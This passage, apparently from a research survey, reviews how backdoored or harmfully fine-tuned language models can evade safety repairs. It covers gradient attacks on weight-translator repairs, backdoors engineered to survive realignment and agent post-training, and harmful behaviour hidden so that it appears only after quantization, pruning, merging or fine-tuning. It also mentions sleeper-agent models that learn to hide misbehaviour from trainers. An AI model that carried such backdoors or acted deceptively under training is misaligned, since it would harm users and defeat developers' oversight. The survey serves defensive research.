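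∇L(W) = Jᵀ ∇L(T(W)),

where W is the released adapter and J holds the slope of every output of the translator with respect to every input. The left side is the direction in which to change the released adapter. A single backward calculation through the translator yields all of it, however many weights there are.

A translator could block this signal by sending every adapter to the same safe point. All the slopes would then be zero and nothing a publisher did would affect the result, but the repaired adapters would be identical and lose their separate expertise. A repair that preserves what each adapter learned has to let differences between the input adapters affect the output, and an attacker can use those differences too. This doesn't prove that every useful repair is vulnerable, since a tool might let through only harmless differences, but NeWTral evidently lets through some harmful ones.

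### A publisher who can only query the tool

Suppose instead that a company keeps the translator on its own server. Anyone can upload an adapter and download the corrected version, but nobody outside the company sees the translator's weights, so the publisher can no longer calculate J directly.

The publisher can still estimate slopes by trial. In the invented example, submitting 10 returns 6 and submitting 12 returns 7, so the estimated slope is ½. Doing this one weight at a time is impractical for a real adapter. At rank 32, the two thin matrices beside a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contain 262,144 numbers. At 565 seconds per query, one query for each number would take more than four and a half years.

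That figure is no guide to security, however, because it describes the slowest attack and an attacker has better options. Each reply contains the complete corrected adapter, so it reveals the exact correction for that input. The paper describes the architecture and the training data is public, so a publisher could also train a substitute translator and optimise against it. An adapter prepared this way might also defeat the real translator, depending on how similar the two translators are. The experiment in Section 4.9 doesn't test this, because it gives the publisher the real translator.

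A more restrictive service would return only the repaired model's answers. The publisher would then learn whether an attempt had worked but not what the translator had done to the weights, so each query would provide much less information. The service could also limit the number of queries or refuse suspicious uploads. But hiding a tool's design is unlikely to be enough, since Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually beat MELON without any information about how it worked.

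Testers can also mistake missing gradients for security in tools that read weights. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor and Fetaya (2025) studied classifiers whose input is the weights of a small network that represents a signal, such as an image. These classifiers resisted standard gradient attacks better than ordinary classifiers did. They traced the resistance to obscured gradients, which arise when the small network is fitted to the signal, and found that it had limits against other kinds of attack. An adapter's publisher has an easier task because they set the weights directly, without a fitting step.

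### HyperSafe, which repairs while the model runs

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) also uses a trained network, but doesn't change the fine-tuned weights. It adds a side network, 3% to 4% of the model's size, that reads the model's internal activity on each prompt and scores the prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

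Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. The repairer runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's field through the model and averages its internal state at each layer. The hypernetwork takes these averages as a fingerprint of the model and outputs a matching side network in one pass. Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on side networks that they had trained individually for models fine-tuned on 18 datasets, then tested it on models fine-tuned on four other datasets. They did this for three different splits, which gave 12 test datasets in all.

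Fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful responses to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the set of test requests. HyperSafe brought it below 1% in every case. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen2-7B. On LLaMA-3-8B, the one-example repair from *Safety at One Shot* also left few harmful responses, but it lowered average accuracy to 54.0%, a much larger loss than the paper reported in its own tests.

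The side networks learned from two kinds of prompt, ordinary task questions and openly harmful requests, so they could score well partly by recognising what a task question looks like. The reported utility tests use the same kinds of task, so they would not measure how often HyperSafe refuses an everyday request that merely sounds dangerous.

The side network may also be less specific to each model than the design suggests. Aliev and colleagues generated side networks for models fine-tuned with LoRA and reused them, unchanged, on fully fine-tuned versions, where at most 0.1% of responses were harmful. Such reuse is convenient for a repairer, but it suggests that an attacker who prepares for one side network might also defeat others like it.

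HyperSafe has not undergone a test like the one in Section 4.9. All the models in its experiments were fine-tuned on ordinary task datasets with no attacker involved, so the results support a claim only about accidental damage.

In principle, an informed publisher could attack this repair in a similar way. The publisher controls the model's weights, and so influences both the fingerprint that the hypernetwork takes as input and the internal activity that the side network scores. Although the final decision is a hard cut-off, the score varies smoothly, so anyone with a copy of the trained networks could compute its gradients.

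To defeat NeWTral, the publisher needs the translator to output harmful weights. HyperSafe leaves the weights harmful, so the publisher would instead need the side network to miss harmful prompts. The model's internal activity would have to look harmless to the side network but still carry enough of the request for the model to answer it. That may be harder than defeating NeWTral, but only an adaptive test could show whether it is.

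Like SLDR's router, HyperSafe protects only those who run it. NeWTral builds its correction into the adapter, so copies of the adapter keep the correction until someone trains them further.

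## Harmful behaviour that survives further safety training

To get past realignment, a publisher has to give the model harmful behaviour that further training doesn't remove. The publisher usually has no formula to work around and no trained network to optimise against, and can't know exactly which examples the repairer will use.

Harmful behaviour can survive a repair by chance or because an attacker designed it to. The attackers in the experiments below differ widely in what they had prepared for.

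### Realignment against a backdoor in 2023

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, first tested plain harmful fine-tuning, which raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat on 300 harmful questions from 0% to 96.7%. They then realigned the model with 20 refusals and 400 ordinary conversations, which brought the rate back to 0%. Realignment worked just as well on Llama-2-13b-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a second set of questions, the three realigned models answered at most 6%.

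Any audit would also catch a plain attack, so Cao and colleagues made the harmful behaviour depend on a trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored models refused more than 90% of the 300 questions, so an auditor would have seen little wrong with them. Other attacks need no trigger in the input, because the harmful behaviour appears once someone compresses, merges or retrains the weights.

Backdoors of the kind then common in research passed the audit but did not survive realignment. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the stronger of two such backdoors worked 94.7% of the time at first, 42% after light realignment and 2% after a longer course. Cao and colleagues then designed backdoors to last. On the same model, one of these worked 96.3% of the time at first, 91% after light realignment, 92% after the longer course and 25.3% after the heaviest realignment they tried. On the larger Llama model and on GPT-3.5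 Turbo, the same backdoor still worked 72% of the time after the heaviest realignment.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference by how the model processes a triggered request. A repairer who doesn't know the trigger can train only on plain harmful requests, and what the model learns from them carries over to triggered requests if it processes both in much the same way. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity on the plain and triggered versions of a request was 0.82 to 0.95 for the ordinary backdoors and 0.43 to 0.72 for the lasting ones. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only a few backdoors, which also differed in other ways.

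More realignment would presumably have weakened the backdoor further and lowered the quality of the model's conversation. On a ten-point test of conversation quality, Llama-2-13b-chat scored 6.65 originally, 6.05 with the backdoor and 4.98 after the heaviest realignment. Llama-2-7b-chat lost more from the backdoor than from realignment, falling from 6.27 to 5.68 and then to 5.36.

This was an adaptive attack on realignment as a method, because the attacker expected training on refusals and designed the attack to withstand it. The repairer even had an advantage, since the refusals came from the same benchmark as the main test questions. The models are now several generations old and the repair was small, so the percentages are of historical interest. But the experiment showed early on that successful realignment after a plain attack gives no assurance that realignment will work after a hidden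 one.

### *Sleeper Agents*

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors survive the fuller safety training that a developer would use. One backdoor made a model write code with security flaws when a trigger appeared. The backdoored behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the people training them. It persisted even when the researchers trained the models to behave this way without writing out the reasoning.

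The failure differed between methods. With reinforcement learning, the code backdoors stayed active, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more flaws than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues considered both chance and improved ability as explanations for the increase.

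Adversarial training gave a more worrying result. Trainers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, but this could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the trainers' prompts, which makes the repair look successful, but still misbehaves when the trigger appears.

*Sleeper Agents* studies a case between harmful behaviour that survives safety training by chance and an adaptive attack. Hubinger and colleagues built some of the models to reason about how to get through training, but they did not optimise the weights against the specific safety training that followed. Later researchers optimised for persistence, but mostly against ordinary training rather than safety training.

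### When the training signals agree

Training changes the weights in small steps, so a backdoor's survival depends on what each step does to it. Let L_task be the model's loss on the legitimate training data and L_bd its loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the harmful behaviour. One step of size η on the legitimate data moves the weights by −η∇L_task. To a first approximation, this changes the backdoor loss by

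−η ∇L_bd · ∇L_task.

The dot product is positive when the gradients of the task loss and the backdoor loss point in broadly the same direction. Learning the task then also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor even though no training example contains the trigger. When the gradients point in opposite directions, learning the task weakens the backdoor.

A hypothetical model with two weights illustrates the three possible outcomes. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and the task gradient is (3, 1). If the backdoor gradient is (−1, −1), the dot product is −4, and the step raises the backdoor loss by 0.4. If it is (1, −3), the dot product is zero, and the step leaves that loss unchanged. If it is (1, 1), the dot product is 4, and the step lowers the loss by 0.4.

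The developers of the one-example repair found that refusals and harmful answers have almost exactly opposite gradients, which is partly why plain harmful fine-tuning is easy to repair. A backdoor survives realignment if its gradient does not point opposite to the refusal gradient.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Trojan, an attack designed to align the backdoor's gradient with that of an ordinary task, here judging whether a film review is positive. On one small model, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for a standard backdoor and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Both backdoors worked every time at first. After further training on clean film reviews, the standard backdoor worked 70% of the time, while P-Trojan still worked every time.

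Cui and colleagues next trained the models on programming and mathematics, while still mixing in some film reviews. On all three models, which had 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, P-Trojan kept a success rate of 99% or 100%. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, leaving out the reviews lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 67% and accuracy on the reviews from 88% to 81%. Mixing in the reviews therefore helped preserve both the skill the user wanted and the backdoor. The same conflict arises with repair tools designed to keep what a model has learned.

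P-Trojan's attacker prepared for further training without knowing which tasks would follow. But the cleaning step used ordinary task data, not refusals of harmful requests, and the planted behaviour was fairly harmless, since the model apologised and declined to answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the gradient explanation but only indirect evidence about safety repair. The backdoor was also fairly easy to detect in use, since an existing detector that inspects internal activity caught 99% of triggered inputs, although it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

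### Backdoors in software agents

Zhan and colleagues studied a more current situation, in which a developer trains someone else's model into an agent that fixes software, first by supervised fine-tuning on successful examples and then by reinforcement learning on real tasks. The model has a backdoor that makes the agent send private credentials to an attacker when a trigger appears in material it reads.

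The supervised stage removed most of the effect of an ordinary backdoor, cutting its success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second version of the test, the rate rose during reinforcement learning on two models, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so chance could easily explain these increases, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether they would recur.

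These results also complicate the finding about model size in *Sleeper Agents*, since the ordinary backdoor lasted best in the middle-sized model. The kind of backdoor and the later training may matter as much as model size.

Survival through the supervised stage was associated with greater agreement between gradients in the released model and with a stronger backdoor, meaning one with a lower initial loss. A backdoor with a very low loss can weaken more before it stops working. When Zhan and colleagues varied strength and held agreement roughly constant, the weakest versions ended with a success rate of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. Greater agreement also helped, though less consistently. They could separate the two properties only approximately, and the first-order formula describes a single training step, whereas the developer's supervised training had 3,000.

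They then built PERSISTBD, which increases both properties before the model's release. The attacker knew the kind of task the developer would train on and the agent software it would use, but did not have the developer's data. On the 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor's success rate was 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The table compares ordinary backdoors with backdoors that an attacker designed to survive further training, after both kinds underwent the same training. Cao and colleagues report ranges because they tested two backdoors of each kind.

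| Study and model | Training after the attack | Success rate, ordinary backdoor | Success rate, backdoor built to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-chat | Longer safety realignment | 1–2% | 76–92% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-chat | Heaviest safety realignment | about 1% | 25–51% |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Clean film reviews, then programming and mathematics | 2% | 100% |
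| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Software tasks, supervised then reinforcement | 7% | 22% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Software tasks, supervised then reinforcement | 20% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | Software tasks, supervised then reinforcement | 8% | 36% |

Preparation made a large difference in every comparison, but only the Cao rows involve a safety repair. The developers in the other rows were not trying to remove anything.

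The attack on agents also made the largest model worse at solving software problems, which the table doesn't include. The clean 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 problems. With the ordinary backdoor it solved 20, and it never recovered during the developer's training. PERSISTBD caused no further loss, but a developer who compared the released model with the original would have had good reason to reject it. The attacker therefore preserved the harmful behaviour but failed the utility requirement of the informed publisher's problem. The two smaller models solved none of the problems before the attack, so we can't tell from their results whether a backdoor always reduces performance this much.

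### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Several people may modify a model on a public hub in turn, some making it harmful and others trying to make it safe. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods, without backdoors, for both damaging a model's safety and repairing it. Four of the methods train a model to imitate example responses. The other two learn from pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does something similar and also trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

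ORPO was the most effective attack, and the only one of the six that broke the safety of Gemma-2-9B. DPO was generally the best repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored the most safety except after attacks with LoRA and a compressed variant of LoRA, but it also noticeably lowered utility. Utility hardly changed on Gemma-2-9B.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. An attacker replaces stock refusals with specific harmful answers, and training a model to imitate examples works well for that narrow aim. Safe responses vary much more, so a model that imitates them may learn their wording and miss what makes them safe, while comparing two responses shows it which one is safer. This explanation is better treated as a hypothesis, because part of the evidence comes from tracing a single harmful prompt through the models' layers.

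When Zhang and colleagues realigned Gemma models that an attack had failed to break, three of the six methods made the models less safe. Anyone repairing a model should therefore test it beforehand as well as afterwards.

They then attacked and repaired Llama-3.1-8B five times in succession, using ORPO for both. In later rounds, the model tended to be less harmful after an attack and more harmful after a repair than in earlier rounds. Utility declined modestly. One possible reason is that each round added a new adapter on top of the earlier ones, which stayed merged into the weights, so later rounds did not start from a clean model.

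Neither side changed its data or method between rounds, so the experiment did not test opponents who learn from each other. It also does not show how DPO would perform over several rounds. But it does suggest that a model's history matters to a repairer, because a model that has already been through several attacks and repairs may be harder to restore than a newly damaged one. The person who downloads a model usually has no record of that history.

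### Repair when the trigger is known

A repairer who knows the trigger can compare the model's behaviour with and without it, and target the repair at the difference. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) do this with NEEDLE, an edit to the weights that involves no further training. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and average its internal activity at each layer. The difference between the two averages, adjusted and scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction b.

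The obvious edit would stop each layer from writing anything along b. But b overlaps with the directions that the model uses for refusal, so this edit damages safety. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, it raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and looks for new weights W* that satisfy

bᵀW* = 0 and RᵀW* = RᵀW.

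The first equation removes the backdoor direction from the layer's output, and the second leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged. The solution is

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², with u = (I − RRᵀ)b,

where u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. For example, take an output with two coordinates, of which the first carries refusal, and let b be (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0, 0.8), and the edit turns an output of (4, 2) into (4, −3). The refusal coordinate is still 4, and the component along b is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. NEEDLE applies the edit one layer at a time and corrects for small shifts that the earlier edits cause. In the same test on Gemma, the full method raised the share of harmful responses by 5.8 points instead of 14.

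NEEDLE cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. General ability fell by less than 1% on both models. Plain fine-tuning on clean data left the average rate at 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. Only one of the four rival defences came close on either model. It reached 5% on Gemma but cut general ability by about 15% and raised the share of harmful responses by about 20 points.

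NEEDLE did worst against backdoors that caused unwarranted refusals, leaving backdoor success rates of up to 15.5% on Qwen. The direction of such a backdoor lies close to the directions that NEEDLE protects. If it lay entirely within their span, u would be zero and the formula would have no solution. The other planted behaviours were insults and leaked keys in computer code, and none of the six backdoors made a model answer harmful requests. A backdoor like that of Cao and colleagues switches refusal off, so its direction may also overlap heavily with refusal, and the average results could overstate how well NEEDLE would work against it.

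Kim and colleagues used attack methods that others had already published, so their results don't cover a publisher who prepared for NEEDLE. They also assume that someone has already found the trigger. Other researchers are working on recovering triggers from weights, but a repairer can't rely on that work succeeding. For some kinds of model, cryptographic methods can produce backdoors that no efficient test would find.

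#### Training a model to ignore the trigger

A repairer who knows the trigger might also try to unlearn the backdoor by training the model away from the attacker's chosen output. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain why this can fail in a text classifier. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article as sport. Training can lower the probability of "sport", but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so some other label becomes more likely. The trigger may now make the classifier label every article as business. The original attack's success rate would be zero, but the trigger would still control the output.

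Their alternative trains the model to give the same output whether or not the trigger is present. If p is the model's set of label probabilities for a text and q its set for the same text with the trigger, the main term to minimise is

KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The sum is zero only when p and q are identical, so moving the error to another label earns nothing. Other terms align the model's internal activity on the two texts, maintain its accuracy and keep the weights close to their starting values.

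Chapagain and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy on triggered text between each repaired classifier and one never trained on poisoned data. Their method did better than the best rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but its results varied widely. In one test on Llama-2 the gap was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the best rival, but in one test on Mistral it was 31.7.

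The method is not yet ready to repair a chat model. All the experiments use classifiers with a few fixed labels, whereas a chat model can produce any text. Chapagain and colleagues estimate the trigger from suspicious examples in the poisoned training data, but someone who downloads finished weights doesn't have that data. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Repair when the trigger is unknown

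In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a repair for the more usual situation, in which the repairer has only the weights and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. The repairer plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The repairer hopes the two backdoors share enough of their internal mechanism for this training to remove the hidden one too.

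The 115 experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools for tasks such as banking and file management. The repairer's planting of a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones without further treatment. The original backdoor survived intact in 15 runs and in part in 10. In another 19, the original trigger still worked but set off the behaviour that the repairer had planted. A test that checked only for the attacker's chosen action would have counted those 19 as repaired.

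Unlearning the planted backdoor then suppressed most of the original backdoors that remained. In 35 of the 40 runs that went through both steps, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. The wording of the training data seemed to matter. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, the rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and utility fell by about 4 percentage points. When it learned to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

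The type of trigger also mattered. When the planted trigger was the same general type as the hidden one, the original behaviour never survived the first step intact, although the model sometimes switched to the planted behaviour. A repairer who doesn't know the hidden trigger's type might improve their chances by planting triggers of several types, though this would take more training.

Huang and colleagues did not optimise any of the original backdoors to resist the procedure. The closest they came to testing a prepared attacker was a publisher who installs two to four backdoors at once in case some are removed. The first step erased only about 36% of these backdoors. After the second step, 19 of 21 had a success rate below 5%. The full procedure worked fairly well against this simple precaution, but a publisher who needs only one backdoor to survive would still sometimes succeed. No one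 in these studies tried the procedure on P-Trojan or PERSISTBD, which would be a much harder test.

Erasing the action also did not always erase the model's recognition of the trigger. One repaired model gave normal output but still showed signs of recognition in its middle layers. A suppressed backdoor might therefore return after a little further training, as refusal does after harmful fine-tuning. This would be worth testing.

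Huang and colleagues could count the backdoors that survived because they had planted them. Someone who repairs a model without knowing the trigger sees it behave well both before and after the repair, so they can't tell whether the repair removed a backdoor, missed one or had nothing to remove.

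## Harmful behaviour that appears only after a model is altered

An ordinary backdoor responds to a trigger in the input, but a publisher can instead build one that responds to a change in the model itself. The released model behaves well until a user compresses it, merges it with another or trains it further. The user triggers the harmful behaviour unknowingly, and the publisher needs no contact with the model after release. Many repair tools also prune, quantize, merge or retrain models, so a repair could in principle trigger the harmful behaviour it is supposed to remove.

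### Why a small change can act as a trigger

Rounding is the simplest example. Suppose a model refuses a certain request when a thousand of its weights add up to more than 3,200, and each of them is 3.4. The sum is 3,400, so the model refuses. Quantization to whole numbers changes each weight by only 0.4, to 3, but the sum drops to 3,000 and the model answers. In an ordinary model, the rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, but here the publisher chose weights that all round down.

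Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that quantization also turns many different sets of weights into the same compressed model. Rounding to whole numbers, for instance, turns any value between 2.5 and 3.5 into 3. A publisher can start from a compressed model that misbehaves and search the full-precision models that round to it for one that behaves well. A safety test of the full-precision model therefore doesn't show that the compressed one is safe.

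If T is the alteration and H(θ) is the harmfulness of a model with weights θ, the publisher wants weights for which H(θ) is low and H(T(θ)) is high. An informed publisher solves a similar problem against a repair tool, with the repair R in place of T, but without the requirement that the released model look safe.

### From image classifiers to language models

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained image classifiers to fail when a user quantized them. One network classified 93.2% of test images correctly at 32-bit precision and 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing among ten classes. An ordinary network of the same design scored 93.6% at both. The researchers also hid a backdoor in a network of this design that succeeded 11.3% of the time before 8-bit quantization and 99.2% after it.

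*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes backdoors that appear only after a network is compressed by pruning or quantization. After compression, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time in most settings. Two leading detectors were unlikely to find them in the uncompressed networks.

Other researchers extended quantization attacks to language models in 2024. Dardini and colleagues later applied one to two translation models, which they prepared to swap friend and foe when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models swapped none of the relevant terms in the test messages, but after 4-bit quantization they swapped 82% and 85%. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. Even before quantization, the preparation lowered translation quality by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point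 scale, a drop that a strict acceptance test could catch.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, used pruning to trigger harmful behaviour. Pruning methods delete the weights that seem to matter least, and different methods mostly select the same ones. The publisher puts the harmful behaviour in weights that will probably survive and cancels it with weights that will probably be deleted. In a Qwen2.5-7B model prepared this way, deleting the smallest 20% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 9.3% to 95.7%. The same pruning raised the original model's rate only from 7.7% to 8.0%. Before pruning, a prepared Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original, with a rate of 2.0% against 7.3%.

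A user's own fine-tuning is harder to anticipate, because the publisher knows neither the data nor the settings. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called FAB, which simulates a short fine-tuning run on general instructions while the model is being prepared. The attacked version of Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate of 3.1% as released and 94.7% after a user trained it on mathematics problems. The same training raised the original model's rate from 4.4% to 24.2%, so only part of the increase comes from the attack.

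The results for FAB are more mixed than Gloaguen and colleagues suggest when they describe it as robust to the user's choices. One test used a smaller model meant to start inserting advertisements after further training. Training it on medical questions produced advertisements in 44% of answers at the default settings, 9% with LoRA, and less than 5% at each of three other learning rates. FAB also lowered the 3-billion-weight model's score on a programming test from 56.7% to 42.7%. Preparing a model this way takes a lot of computation, and the largest model they tried had 3 billion weights.

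### One model prepared for many alterations

Most of these attacks work only for the kind of alteration that the publisher planned for. When Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, reproduced an earlier quantization attack, it succeeded 96% of the time after quantization and 1% after pruning. An earlier pruning attack succeeded 67% of the time after pruning and 8% after quantization. A publisher who couldn't predict what users would do had to gamble on one alteration. (This is a different group from the Zhan and colleagues who studied backdoors in software agents.)

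A malicious publisher can treat every alteration as a small perturbation of the weights. Quantization, pruning and merging work differently, but each moves the weights a limited distance in a roughly predictable way. The publisher can therefore imitate them all during training with little compute, and teach the model to behave well with the released weights and badly with perturbed ones.

The experiments covered four models, three kinds of planted behaviour and 13 alterations, for a total of 156 combinations. After alteration, one kind of prepared model stopped refusing harmful requests, another inserted a brand name into its answers, and the third gained a backdoor that made it reply in Chinese when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. For each model and behaviour, a single set of released weights had to work for all 13 alterations. The attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of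 the 156 combinations.

A threshold of 20% is lenient, but for harmful requests, 49 of the 52 combinations reached it and 40 exceeded 50%. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse, for some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7% | 1% | 11% | 0% |
| None (prepared model) | 6% | 5% | 13% | 5% |
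| 4-bit quantization, NF4 format | 76% | 71% | 71% | 90% |
| 4-bit quantization, GGUF format | 11% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Deleting the smallest 20% of weights | 95% | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| Deleting 20% of weights by the Wanda score | 94% | 77% | 66% | 9% |
| Removing three layers (ShortGPT) | 95% | 89% | 89% | 73% |
| Merging by simple averaging | 98% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Merging by the DARE method | 93% | 83% | 34% | 11% |

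The judge counted any response that didn't refuse as a success, so nonsense from a damaged model would have counted too. Such nonsense probably doesn't explain much of the effect, because when Zhan and colleagues tested three alterations on the Llama model prepared to insert a brand name, it kept at least 98% of the average benchmark performance of an original model altered in the same way.

How often the attack worked varied considerably with the user's settings. Some quantization and pruning methods calibrate by running sample texts through the model first. For the brand-name behaviour on Llama, one 4-bit method triggered the attack in 16% of answers with its default sample texts and in 82% to 95% with three other sets. The same method at 8 bits triggered it in 3%, probably because the weights changed too little.

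#### Alterations that the publisher did not plan for

Zhan and colleagues then tried six compression methods that they had not imitated in training, again testing the brand-name behaviour on Llama. Five triggered the behaviour in 96% to 99% of answers, and the sixth in 15%. Three of the five use singular value decomposition to replace each weight matrix with a simpler one. The prepared model seems to have become sensitive to a wide range of changes to its weights.

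Fine-tuning on harmless data could also trigger the behaviour. After 100 steps of training on Wikipedia text, the brand name appeared in 71% of answers, and after 1,500 steps it still appeared in 46%. Training on programming instructions never triggered it. It isn't clear which data will trigger it, and this test was not run on the models prepared to answer harmful requests.

The attack lowers the model's performance, which a careful user might notice. The Llama model prepared to answer harmful requests kept about 91% of its benchmark performance on average, but its programming score fell from 63.4% to 51.8%. Qwen3-4B kept 94%. The pruning attack, FAB and *All-in-One* all come from the same laboratory at ETH Zurich, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

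### Could a repair be the trigger?

None of these researchers applied a published repair tool to a prepared model. The idea that a repair could trigger harmful behaviour is therefore an inference from related operations, and is more convincing for some tools than for others.

Merging is the closest parallel to repair, since tools such as SafeMERGE blend parts of a fine-tuned model with a safe one. Zhan and colleagues used simple averaging to merge their prepared Llama and Qwen3 models with public models that answered at most 3% of harmful requests, and the merged models answered 98% and 95%. Blending with a safe model therefore doesn't guarantee a safe result, though a merge designed for safety might do better, because the public models were ordinary fine-tuned models with no special role in restoring refusals.

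The merging results also matter for tools that shrink a weight change, as projection does. Removing all of a weight change restores the original model, but removing only part of it made the brand-name model worse. The unmerged model named the brand in 1% of answers. The merged model named it in 61% of answers when it kept four fifths of the prepared weight change, and in every answer when it kept only one fifth. A publisher can thus make a weight change that is harmless at full strength but harmful at partial strength, and projection leaves it at partial strength. The result may not carry over to Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, however, because they shrink some directions much more than others, whereas averaging shrinks them all equally.

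The evidence is less direct for truncation tools such as DG-Hard. The compression methods that triggered the brand name through singular value decomposition simplify the whole weight matrix, while DG-Hard simplifies only the difference between the fine-tuned and original models. BitDelta, another of the five successful triggers, also works on that difference, storing it at one bit per weight. This makes it plausible that DG-Hard could trigger hidden behaviour too, although BitDelta keeps a rough version of every entry and DG-Hard deletes whole patterns.

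The existing attack is poorly suited to Antidote, which repairs models by pruning. Antidote scores weights by the same formula as the Wanda pruning method, but it deletes the highest-scoring weights, while Wanda deletes the lowest. The cancelling weights in Egashira and colleagues' attack have low scores, so Antidote would probably leave most of them in place. To exploit Antidote, a publisher would have to put the cancelling effect in high-scoring weights. These weights also matter for ordinary text, so it might be harder to keep the model useful after the repair.

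Q-realign quantizes the model, which seems likely to trigger planted behaviour, but it also adjusts the quantization to restore refusals. That adjustment may counteract a planted tendency to answer harmful requests. There is less reason to expect it to counteract planted behaviour that Q-realign's malicious prompts don't elicit, such as an inserted advertisement or a backdoor.

The evidence on whether realignment can trigger planted behaviour is mixed. FAB largely failed when the user's training data contradicted the planted behaviour. For example, training on general instructions answered without advertisements left the advertising rate below 1%. Refusals contradict a habit of answering harmful requests, so realignment is unlikely to trigger that habit, but they don't contradict every planted behaviour. In one version of FAB, mathematics training activated an advertisement that appeared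 in 40% of answers when the prompt contained a keyword, and in 0.1% when it didn't. Realignment might activate a behaviour of this kind, and the repairer would see only that the refusals had returned.

A publisher who wants repair to trigger the harmful behaviour also has to get someone to repair a model that looks safe. A repairer who tests the model first and finds nothing wrong has little reason to repair it. The attack makes most sense against a hub or company that repairs every model it receives as a precaution. Such a policy is risky even without an attacker, since realignment can make an undamaged model less safe.

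### Testing the model in the form in which it will run

In 2021, Tian and colleagues recommended running safety tests on the compressed model that users will deploy, a simple defence that later researchers have also recommended. In most of the experiments on harmful requests, even a short test after the alteration would have exposed the attack. Gloaguen and colleagues add that FAB's harmful behaviour appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a user can check for it early and with little compute.

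A repaired model needs to be tested after its last alteration, whatever that is. If a company repairs a model, tests it and then quantizes it, the test can't detect harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization. Further alterations may not disable the attack. When Egashira and colleagues quantized a pruned model that had an attack success rate of 76.7%, the rate was still between 69% and 76%.

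The defence is harder to apply on a public hub. The hub can test the uploaded weights, but its users will compress or merge them in many different ways, and a result for one method is weak evidence about another. Dardini and colleagues prepared a translation model to swap friend and foe terms after 8-bit quantization. It swapped 84% of them in that format, 46% in one 4-bit format and only 5% in two others. Each user would have to test their own version, and many people download models from a hub partly to avoid that work.

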